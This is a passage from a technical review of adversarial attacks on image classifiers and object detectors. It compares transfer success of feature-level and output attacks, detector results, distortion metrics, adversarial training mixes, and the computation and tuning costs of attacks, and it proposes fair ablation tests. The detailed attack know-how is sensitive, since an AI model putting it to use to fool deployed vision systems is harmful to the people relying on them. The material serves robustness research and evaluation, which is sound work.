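| P2FA | 69.3 | 66.8 | 69.5 |
| BFA | 71.1 | 68.9 | 73.5 |
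| MEF | 77.5 | 75.7 | 81.6 |
| OPS | 91.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |

All figures are success rates in percent, calculated from the results for individual models. Some differ from the averages that Wang and colleagues print (38.6% for FIA, for example), which do not always match the rows they summarize. Their averages also include the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools, so the second column is a better measure of transfer.

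ILA beat the momentum attack by only 1.4 points on the other models, and its successor YAILA did worse than the momentum attack, so using an inner layer does not guarantee better transfer. The best feature losses doubled the baseline's success rate, but they also changed how the attack selects and weights features. FIA, RPA and several other attacks have similar targets but very different results, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to the weights. RPA, which computes FIA's weights from images masked in patches of various sizes, averaged a 57.3% success rate on the other models, 21 points more than FIA.

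Attacks on the output did even better. OPS, which keeps the output loss, fooled the other models 21.5 percentage points more often than BFA, the best feature loss. Wang and colleagues caution against comparing different categories of attack directly, because an attacker can combine them and some use many more gradient computations than others. Still, the results show that overfitting is not inherent to output losses, since averaging over altered copies of the image can prevent much of it.

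Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, including any that the model would have got wrong without an attack, so their success rates for defended models can overstate an attack's effect. This is probably why even the plain iterative attack scored 39.7% on an adversarially trained model. The momentum attack scored 40.6% on that model and BFA 44.6%, so the feature losses added very little.

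In targeted attacks, where the victim has to give one particular wrong label, manipulating inner features did not consistently transfer better than manipulating the output, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it does. Some feature losses transferred very poorly. With 300 steps, perturbation decay reached 1.6% and BFA 4.3%, and they fooled even ResNet-50 itself on only 14.2% and 24.8% of images. A method that mixes the image's features with those of clean images reached about 38%. A more direct feature loss, which strengthens features of the target class and weakens those of the original, reached 13.3%, slightly below the 14.8% of an attack that raises the target's logit. An output attack with learned image transformations reached 56.6%.

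### Vision transformers as surrogates

Wang and colleagues also tested attacks built on a vision transformer, ViT. The next table includes the self-ensemble and two other attacks on inner layers, FDAP and ATA. FDAP makes middle-layer features less diverse, since tokens in these models already tend to become more alike with depth. ATA focuses on patches where attention is uncertain and disrupts the embedded tokens. The remaining four attacks mostly change the gradient or the forward pass. PNAPA ignores the gradient through attention and changes only some patches at a time. TGR removes extreme values from the tokens' gradients, and ATT rescales the gradient layer by layer. LL2S randomises parts of the forward pass, for example by dropping some attention weights and shuffling heads.

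| Attack built on ViT | All 13 models | Without ViT | Three other vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | 47.3 | 42.9 | 12.5 |
| FDAP | 48.4 | 44.2 | 46.4 |
| PNAPA | 53.6 | 50.1 | 59.6 |
| Self-ensemble | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |
| TGR | 61.7 | 58.6 | 68.5 |
| ATT | 63.9 | 60.9 | 75.0 |
| LL2S | 75.6 | 73.6 | 85.8 |

The self-ensemble did better than the two other inner-layer attacks, but worse than TGR, ATT and LL2S. It used its own trained surrogate, while the other attacks used a ViT, so the results are not directly comparable. The self-ensemble fooled that ViT on only 66.3% of images, whereas the others fooled it on at least 95%. This lowers the self-ensemble's average over all 13 models. Without that ViT, its lead over FDAP grows from 6.2 to 9.4 points. Some of the lead could come from the different surrogate rather than the extra losses.

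ATA fooled ViT on 99.9% of images and the convolutional VGG-16 on 87.0%, but oddly fooled another transformer, Swin, on only 8.4%. Evidently, damage aimed at one transformer's attention and tokens may not transfer to another. PNAPA, which instead discards the attention gradient, did nearly five times as well as ATA on the three other transformers. These results are a reason for caution about whether the attack by Jayasundara and colleagues, which is very effective at corrupting a detector's attention when the attacker has access to the detector, would transfer to unseen models.

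Wang and colleagues don't list a plain momentum attack with ViT as the surrogate, so readers can use their results to rank these methods but not to measure how much any of them improves on an ordinary output attack with the same surrogate.

### Transfer between object detectors

Winter and colleagues carried out a similar comparison for object detectors. They took seven models trained on COCO and tested them on VOC2007, an older set of photographs with 20 object categories, counting a box as correct if its IoU with the real object exceeded 0.5. Because average precision mixes errors of labelling and location, they added two measures. AP-loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a wrong label costs nothing. The classification success ratio (CSR) is

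$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac{\text{real objects found with the right label}}{\text{all real objects}},$$

where each real object gets the label of the most confident box that overlaps it sufficiently. Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures, but an object that the model misses altogether also lowers it.

Their strongest attack was OSFD (Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion). It suppresses the surrogate's most significant features and amplifies the features around them, which produces false detections. It also alters the image at random during the attack. The table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that each model lost. For comparison, it includes EBAD, an attack that combines several surrogates and tries to make the model mislabel objects.

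| Victim and backbone | Clean mAP | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 |
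| YOLOX, CSPNet | 87.5 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

OSFD built on Faster R-CNN reduced DETR's score from 80.3 to about 5 points, although the attacker never used DETR. DETR's AP-loc fell by 95.9%, to about 3, but its CSR fell by only 68.8%, to about 29. The model still found and correctly labelled more than a quarter of the objects, but false boxes must have ranked above most of the right ones. On YOLOv3, EBAD reduced CSR more than AP-loc, by 51.0% compared with 19.5%.

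Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. This is true of DINO, which lost less than 5% of its mAP to every attack except OSFD, but DETR, which also has a transformer encoder and decoder, was as vulnerable to OSFD as the convolutional detectors. DETR and Faster R-CNN both use a ResNet-50 backbone, whereas DINO uses a large Swin transformer. When the surrogate was a Mask R-CNN with a smaller Swin backbone, DINO's mAP loss rose from 15.4% to 40.2%. Similarity between the surrogate's and target's backbones seems to matter more than whether the detector is a transformer, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the Swin-based Mask R-CNN lost 85.5% of its mAP to OSFD built on YOLOv3.

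The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of OSFD's feature loss. EBAD is designed only to change labels, while OSFD can cause any kind of error, and mAP counts them all. OSFD also includes random image alterations, which considerably helped attacks that use output losses in the tests on classifiers. A fair test would give an output loss the same freedom and alterations. The attack of Nazeri and colleagues, which uses DETR's own intermediate decoder losses, transferred well to other DETRs but much less well to Faster R-CNN.

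Winter and colleagues excluded AFOG, an output attack by Yahn and colleagues, from the main comparison because its perturbations were too fragile. AFOG attacks a resized copy of the image. With a perturbation limit of 30 out of 255, it reduced DETR's score to 13.2 points on that copy, but resizing the attacked image to its original dimensions brought the score back to 66.6. An older output attack, TOG, reduced one implementation of YOLOv3 from 78.7 to 1.9 points, but the same kind of attack left another implementation at 59.5.

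### How visible the changes were

Transfer attacks often limit how much they change pixel values, but Winter and colleagues found that attacks apply this limit differently. In EBAD, $\epsilon$ limits the total change, while in CAA, another mislabelling attack, it limits the change at each step. OSFD with $\epsilon=5$ produced a maximum change of 7. The researchers therefore measured the finished images with several metrics, including LPIPS, which compares the features a trained classifier computes for two images. A higher LPIPS means the images look less alike.

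OSFD built on YOLOv3 had the smallest maximum change of all the attacks, but its LPIPS was 0.19, compared with 0.11 for EBAD with a limit of 10. At a limit of 50, EBAD's LPIPS rose to 0.62 and the pictures were visibly distorted. Winter and colleagues informally judged from examples that changes with an average LPIPS under 0.2 were hardly visible and that those above 0.3 left visible artefacts. The L2 norm followed LPIPS more closely than the L-infinity norm did. LPIPS also varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 0.13 around a mean of 0.31 for CAA at its higher setting.

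LPIPS measures the distance between hidden features, here those of the convolutional classifier AlexNet. If networks share features, as transfer attacks require, an attack that distorts one network's features will tend to distort AlexNet's as well. OSFD's LPIPS could therefore overstate how visible its changes are to people, although Winter and colleagues also found the changes easier to see than the pixel limit suggested.

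### Training on a mixture of attacks

Winter and colleagues then fine-tuned YOLOv3 on attacked images to see which attacks produce the best training data. The table gives mAP after training on each set. The numbers after CAA and EBAD are their pixel settings, and the last row mixes three OSFD images with every EBAD image.

| Training images | Clean | CAA 30 | EBAD 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
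| Clean | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| OSFD 75%, EBAD 25% | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on OSFD protected the model from OSFD but left it weaker against EBAD, and training on EBAD had the opposite effect. Training on the mixture protected the model from each attack nearly as well as the better of the two, and lowered the score on clean images by only 2.8 points. Replacing some of the attacked images with clean ones helped little. With CAA, using only 25% attacked images recovered about 2 points of clean mAP but lowered the score against OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0.

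These scores probably don't measure resistance to a white-box attacker. The model trained on OSFD scored 73.9 on images from the weaker CAA setting, slightly above its score on clean images. Fine-tuning on clean images alone raised YOLOv3's score against a weak version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. Both results make sense if the researchers made the test images by attacking the original model and reused them on each defended one. In that case, the experiment shows that mixed training stops existing attack images from transferring to the new model, but an attacker with access to that model could build new ones.

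### What transfer says about white-box strength

A successful transfer attack proves that the victim has adversarial examples within the allowed change. It can also expose a weak white-box attack. For example, images built on DETR-R50 did more damage to R50-DC5 than PGD on R50-DC5 itself. But an attack that transfers better than another is not necessarily the stronger white-box attack. When Huang and colleagues used ResNet18 as the surrogate, ILA at the best layer for transfer beat the momentum attack on the unseen models but was weaker on ResNet18 itself. In tests by Wang and colleagues with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NAA fooled the other models more often than the momentum attack did (36.9% against 33.1%) but fooled ResNet-50 itself less often (84.7% against 99.9%).

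White-box success rates near 100% hide differences between attacks. Wang and colleagues' momentum attack and P2FA both fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every image, so their results cannot show which would fool it more often at a smaller perturbation budget $\epsilon$. To find out, an experimenter would have to lower $\epsilon$ until both attacks sometimes fail.

A failed transfer attack is even weaker evidence about the victim's robustness, because a different surrogate might have worked. *TransferBench*, a benchmark for attacks that combine several surrogates, criticises earlier evaluations for neglecting how the choice of surrogate affects success and for leaving out robust victims. Results for the detector DINO show how misleading a failure can be. In Winter and colleagues' tests, DINO with the Swin-L backbone lost at most 40.2% of its mAP, and usually far less, to images built on other detectors.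 With access to the same type of model, Jayasundara and colleagues removed 97% of DINO's average precision on COCO with an attention loss, and Yahn and colleagues removed 96% using only the model's output.

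## What the attacks cost: visibility, computation and tuning

Most of the comparisons so far use one number, the accuracy or average precision that a model keeps under attack. That number also depends on how much the attacker changed the image, how much computation the attack used, and how many settings the researchers tried. An intermediate-layer loss can affect all three, so a lower number alone doesn't show that the loss made the attack better.

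### Fixed limits and penalties

PGD tends to use most of its fixed distortion limit, whereas the distortion of a penalised attack such as Carlini–Wagner depends on the constant $c$, the model and the image. A penalised attack that reduces a detector's average precision to 9 points may therefore be better than a PGD attack that reduces it to 7, if the penalised attack changes the image much less.

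For an image with $n$ pixel values, the two common norms are related by

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

A colour image of 800 by 1200 pixels has 2.88 million values, whose square root is about 1,697. A limit of 8/255 per value therefore permits an L2 norm of up to about 53, which an attack reaches if it changes every value by the full amount. An L2 norm of 5 on the same image is a root-mean-square change of 0.75/255 per value, less than one grey level. But converting between an L2 norm and a per-value limit gives only a range, because an L2 norm of 5 could also come from switching 25 values from 0 to 1, which would leave visible specks.

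Saving an image can erase very small changes. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so rounding removes a change of 0.4/255 to every value, which has an L2 norm of 2.7. The original Carlini–Wagner experiments rounded the images before counting successes, and a fair comparison should also measure distortion after rounding.

The objective of a penalised attack gives a rough ceiling on its distortion. At the clean image $x$ the objective equals $c f(x)$, and the optimiser should end no higher than that. With $\kappa = 0$ the margin loss $f$ cannot fall below zero, so $\|\delta\|_2^2 \le c f(x)$. If $c$ is 5 and the true class leads by 10, the L2 norm is at most 7.1. But if the attacker sums the margins of 100 DETR slots, each 10, the ceiling is 71, more than the 67 that a PGD limit of 10/255 allows on this image. Nazeri and colleagues don't explain how they combined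 the margins, so their values of $c$ don't show how large their changes were. Adding an inner-layer term raises the ceiling on the squared norm by as much as the weighted term can fall.

### Success at every distortion

A fairer comparison plots success against distortion. For a classifier, the attacker looks for the smallest change to each image that fools the model, and the curve shows the share of images for which a change of a given size or smaller is enough. Suppose attack A needs changes with L2 norms of 1, 4 and 9 on three images, and attack B needs 3, 3 and 6. With a limit of 2, A succeeds on one image and B on none. With a limit of 6, A succeeds on two and B on all three. Either attack could look better if a paper reported only one limit.

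Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, turned such curves into a score and used it to rank 102 attack implementations on nine image classifiers. To place budgeted attacks on the same curve, they searched for the smallest limit at which each attack succeeded. They then built an ideal attack by taking the smallest successful change that any implementation had found for each image. The score, called optimality, is

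$$\frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}_{\text{attack}}}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}_{\text{ideal}}}.$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the model's clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the norm at which the ideal attack has fooled the model on every image, and the areas lie under the curves of remaining accuracy from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$. In the example, the ideal attack needs norms of 1, 3 and 6. Attack A's optimality is 0.875 and attack B's is 0.75. The score is relative to the attacks in the pool, so if they all miss the same weakness, the best attack can still score close to 1.

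Accuracy curves for different models also cross, so the models' ranking depends on the perturbation limit. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR10 defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at various L2 limits, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as the limit changed.

A detector needs a slightly different curve, because an attack can disrupt the detection of some objects in an image and not others. The experimenter can run the attack at several limits, or several values of $c$, and plot average precision against the L2 norm of the final perturbations. Nazeri and colleagues ran the plain Carlini–Wagner attack at three values of $c$, so recording the norms would have given them three points on such a curve with almost no extra work. The L2 norm is an imperfect measure of visibility, but Winter and colleagues found that it followed a perceptual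 metric more closely than the L-infinity norm did.

### Where the Carlini–Wagner attack now stands

The attack that Nazeri and colleagues extended is no longer among the strongest against classifiers. In the L2 rankings by Cinà and colleagues, no version of it reached the top five on either CIFAR10 or ImageNet. The table shows the scores of versions from five libraries on two CIFAR10 models.

| L2 attack | Optimality, undefended model | Optimality, adversarially trained model |
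|---|---|---|
| Best attack of any kind | 98.9 | 98.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ART | 84.8 | 68.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner, TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 84.4 |

Two versions of the same attack can differ by 30 points, and a good version comes within about three points of the best attack. On the undefended model, the TorchAttacks version stopped after about 200 of the 1,000 steps that Cinà and colleagues allowed. The ART version uses up the allowance faster because it computes the gradients of the margin's two logits separately. All five versions might do better with more computation, because the researchers shortened the usual search over $c$ to fit the allowance.

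Newer attacks avoid that search. Fast Minimum-Norm, for example, adjusts its limit on the size of the change as it runs, shrinking it after each success and expanding it after each failure, so it needs one run instead of many. Scionis and colleagues built their combinations of attacks from seven methods that look for the smallest successful change, and left out Carlini–Wagner. With 12,000 passes through the model per image, their L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of 13 test models. These benchmarks cover only classifiers, and the ranking could differ for detectors. Still, the Carlini–Wagner attack that the decoder-loss attack beat on COCO used a fixed $c$, which makes it a fairly weak baseline.

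### Counting passes

The most useful unit of computation is a pass through the network. An ordinary gradient step consists of a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. The two passes take roughly the same amount of computation when the weights are fixed.

| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 2 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 20 |
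| Carlini–Wagner, 200 steps, one value of $c$ | 200 | 400 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 200 steps, nine values of $c$ | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Any gradient attack with 3,000 steps | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Original Carlini–Wagner search | 200,000 | 400,000 |

The original search tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 steps each, although 1,000 steps were nearly always enough to come close to the final result. The decoder-loss attack takes 201 steps, one more than the 200-step row. With the same amount of computation, Nazeri and colleagues could have run their ten-step PGD from 20 random starting points and kept the best result for each image.

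Iteration counts are not always comparable. Jayasundara and colleagues list more than 3,000 iterations for GARSDC, an attack that left DETR-R50 with 6.0 points. GARSDC is a black-box method, so many of its iterations may need only forward passes.

Running times are even harder to compare. In Cinà and colleagues' CIFAR10 tests, two L-infinity attacks that both step by the sign of the gradient made almost the same number of passes, but one took 282 seconds and the other 692. Both took about 10 seconds when the researchers processed one image at a time, so the difference probably came from how the code handled batches. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* timed older attacks on object detectors in 2020. The UEA attack took 0.17 seconds and DAG took 7.99, but UEA uses a separately trained generator network, and its time doesn't include the training. UEA was also less effective,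 leaving the detector with 18.07 points of mAP, compared with 3.56 for DAG.

Yahn and colleagues describe AFOG as faster than earlier attacks. It runs for 10 steps, while several of the attacks they compared it with ran for 50, which would account for part of its speed advantage.

### What an inner-layer loss adds to the computation

Adding an inner-layer loss to an output attack takes little extra computation. The forward pass already computes the inner layers and stores their results for the backward pass, and one backward pass can compute the gradient of all the losses added together. Running DETR's prediction heads after the five earlier decoder layers takes about 80 million multiplications, compared with tens of billions for the whole network. Matching predictions to objects may slow the attack more, since each decoder layer needs its own matching and DETR's standard code does this on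 the CPU. An attacker can avoid this delay by matching once at the start and reusing the pairings.

Balancing the losses takes more computation. If the attacker scales each gradient to length 1 before summing, each loss needs its own backward pass. With one output loss and six inner losses, a step takes eight passes (one forward and seven backward) instead of two.

An attention loss also needs memory to store the attention logits it targets. For the 800-by-1200 image, DETR's encoder has about 950 tokens, and the logits of one layer's eight heads take up about 29 megabytes in 32-bit arithmetic, which is little for a modern graphics processor. However, some fast attention code never stores the full set of logits, so the attacker would have to replace it with slower code.

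An inner-layer loss used alone can require less computation than an output loss, because the computation can stop at the layer where the loss applies. In a vision transformer with 12 layers that each need the same amount of computation, a loss after the third layer needs about a quarter of the total, so 200 steps take as much computation as 50 steps with an output loss. The attack by Jayasundara and colleagues saves less because its gradients skip only DETR's decoder, which needs fairly little computation, with 100 slots compared with the encoder's 950 tokens. The saving disappears if the attacker adds an output loss or checks the detections after every step.

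Attacks that train their own heads also need computation for that training. *LAFEAT* trains its head once for each model, then takes up to 6,000 steps per image, which comes to 12,000 passes. Scionis and colleagues report that AutoAttack averaged 6,558 passes per image on a model that kept 66.5% accuracy, and fewer than 200 on a model that kept none. An image that survives AutoAttack therefore takes about 9,800 passes. *LAFEAT* could use about a fifth more computation than AutoAttack on the hardest images, in return for a small lead.

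### The price of tuning

Each added term adds a weight to tune, and often a choice of layer as well. Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each setting, so four weights with five values each give 625 combinations. One weight can stay fixed because multiplying the whole objective by a constant doesn't move its minimum, which reduces the number to 125. Testing these on 100 images with a 200-step attack takes 5 million passes, more than twice the 2 million needed to attack all 5,000 COCO validation images. Nazeri and colleagues do not report how many combinations they tried for their four weights.

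If researchers choose the best combination on the same images they use for the final results, chance will make it look better than it is. Suppose all 125 combinations are equally strong, and the measured average precision varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best combination would appear about 1.3 points stronger than it was. The true bias would be smaller because every run uses the same images, which makes the errors correlated. But even a small bias could matter for the decoder-loss attack on DETR-R50, which beat Carlini–Wagner by only 0.3 points.

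A white-box attacker can legitimately try several settings on each image and keep the best result, as *LAFEAT* does with its mixture weights. Those attempts count towards the attack's computation, and the output attack it is compared with should get the same number.

Weak baseline settings can also make a new attack look good. Cinà and colleagues ran every implementation with its default settings. On ImageNet with an L-infinity limit, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. One difference was the loss: the original code used cross-entropy, while the library used Croce and Hein's scaled margin. In another test, on CIFAR10, a version that made five random starts instead of one scored about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original, because the extra starts used up its passes before it could try smaller limits. A researcher who compared an inner-layer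 attack with either weak version could report a large gain that did not come from the inner layer.

Choosing among attack variants raises the same problem. For example, Jayasundara and colleagues compared the best of four corruption rules on DINO-Swin-L with a single version of AFOG. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing the settings on some models and testing them on others. Scionis and colleagues chose their attack combinations on 17 classifiers, and average optimality on the 13 others differed by less than 0.4 percentage points. An experimenter could choose the layer and weights for an inner-layer attack in the same way.

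### A fair test of an inner-layer term

To measure how much an inner-layer loss term contributes, an experimenter would remove only that term and keep the images, random starting points, optimiser and number of passes the same. Both versions of the attack would use the same non-saturating output loss and, for a detector, the same kind of loss on the final boxes.

Each version needs its own tuning, with the same number of trials, on images outside the test set. The experimenter would then run both versions at several levels of distortion and compare average precision at equal L2 norms, measured after rounding. For a penalised attack, the experimenter would adjust $c$ separately for each version, because the same $c$ can produce different distortions.

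Such a test is feasible on one graphics processor. Tuning and testing both versions of a 200-step attack would take about 15 million passes, or about nine days at an assumed 20 passes per second. This estimate covers tuning with 20 settings on 200 images, then testing at five distortion levels from three starting points on 1,000 images.

A useful third version would replace the inner-layer gradient with a random one of the same size. If it did just as well, the inner-layer term would only be helping the optimiser escape poor positions, and the layer would have contributed no useful information.

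The number of steps affects how to interpret the result. If the inner-layer term helps after ten steps but the attacks with and without it perform equally well after 1,000, the term speeds up the search without exposing a weakness that the output attack misses. If the gap remains after the output attack has stopped improving from several starting points, the term has helped find adversarial images that the output loss alone did not.
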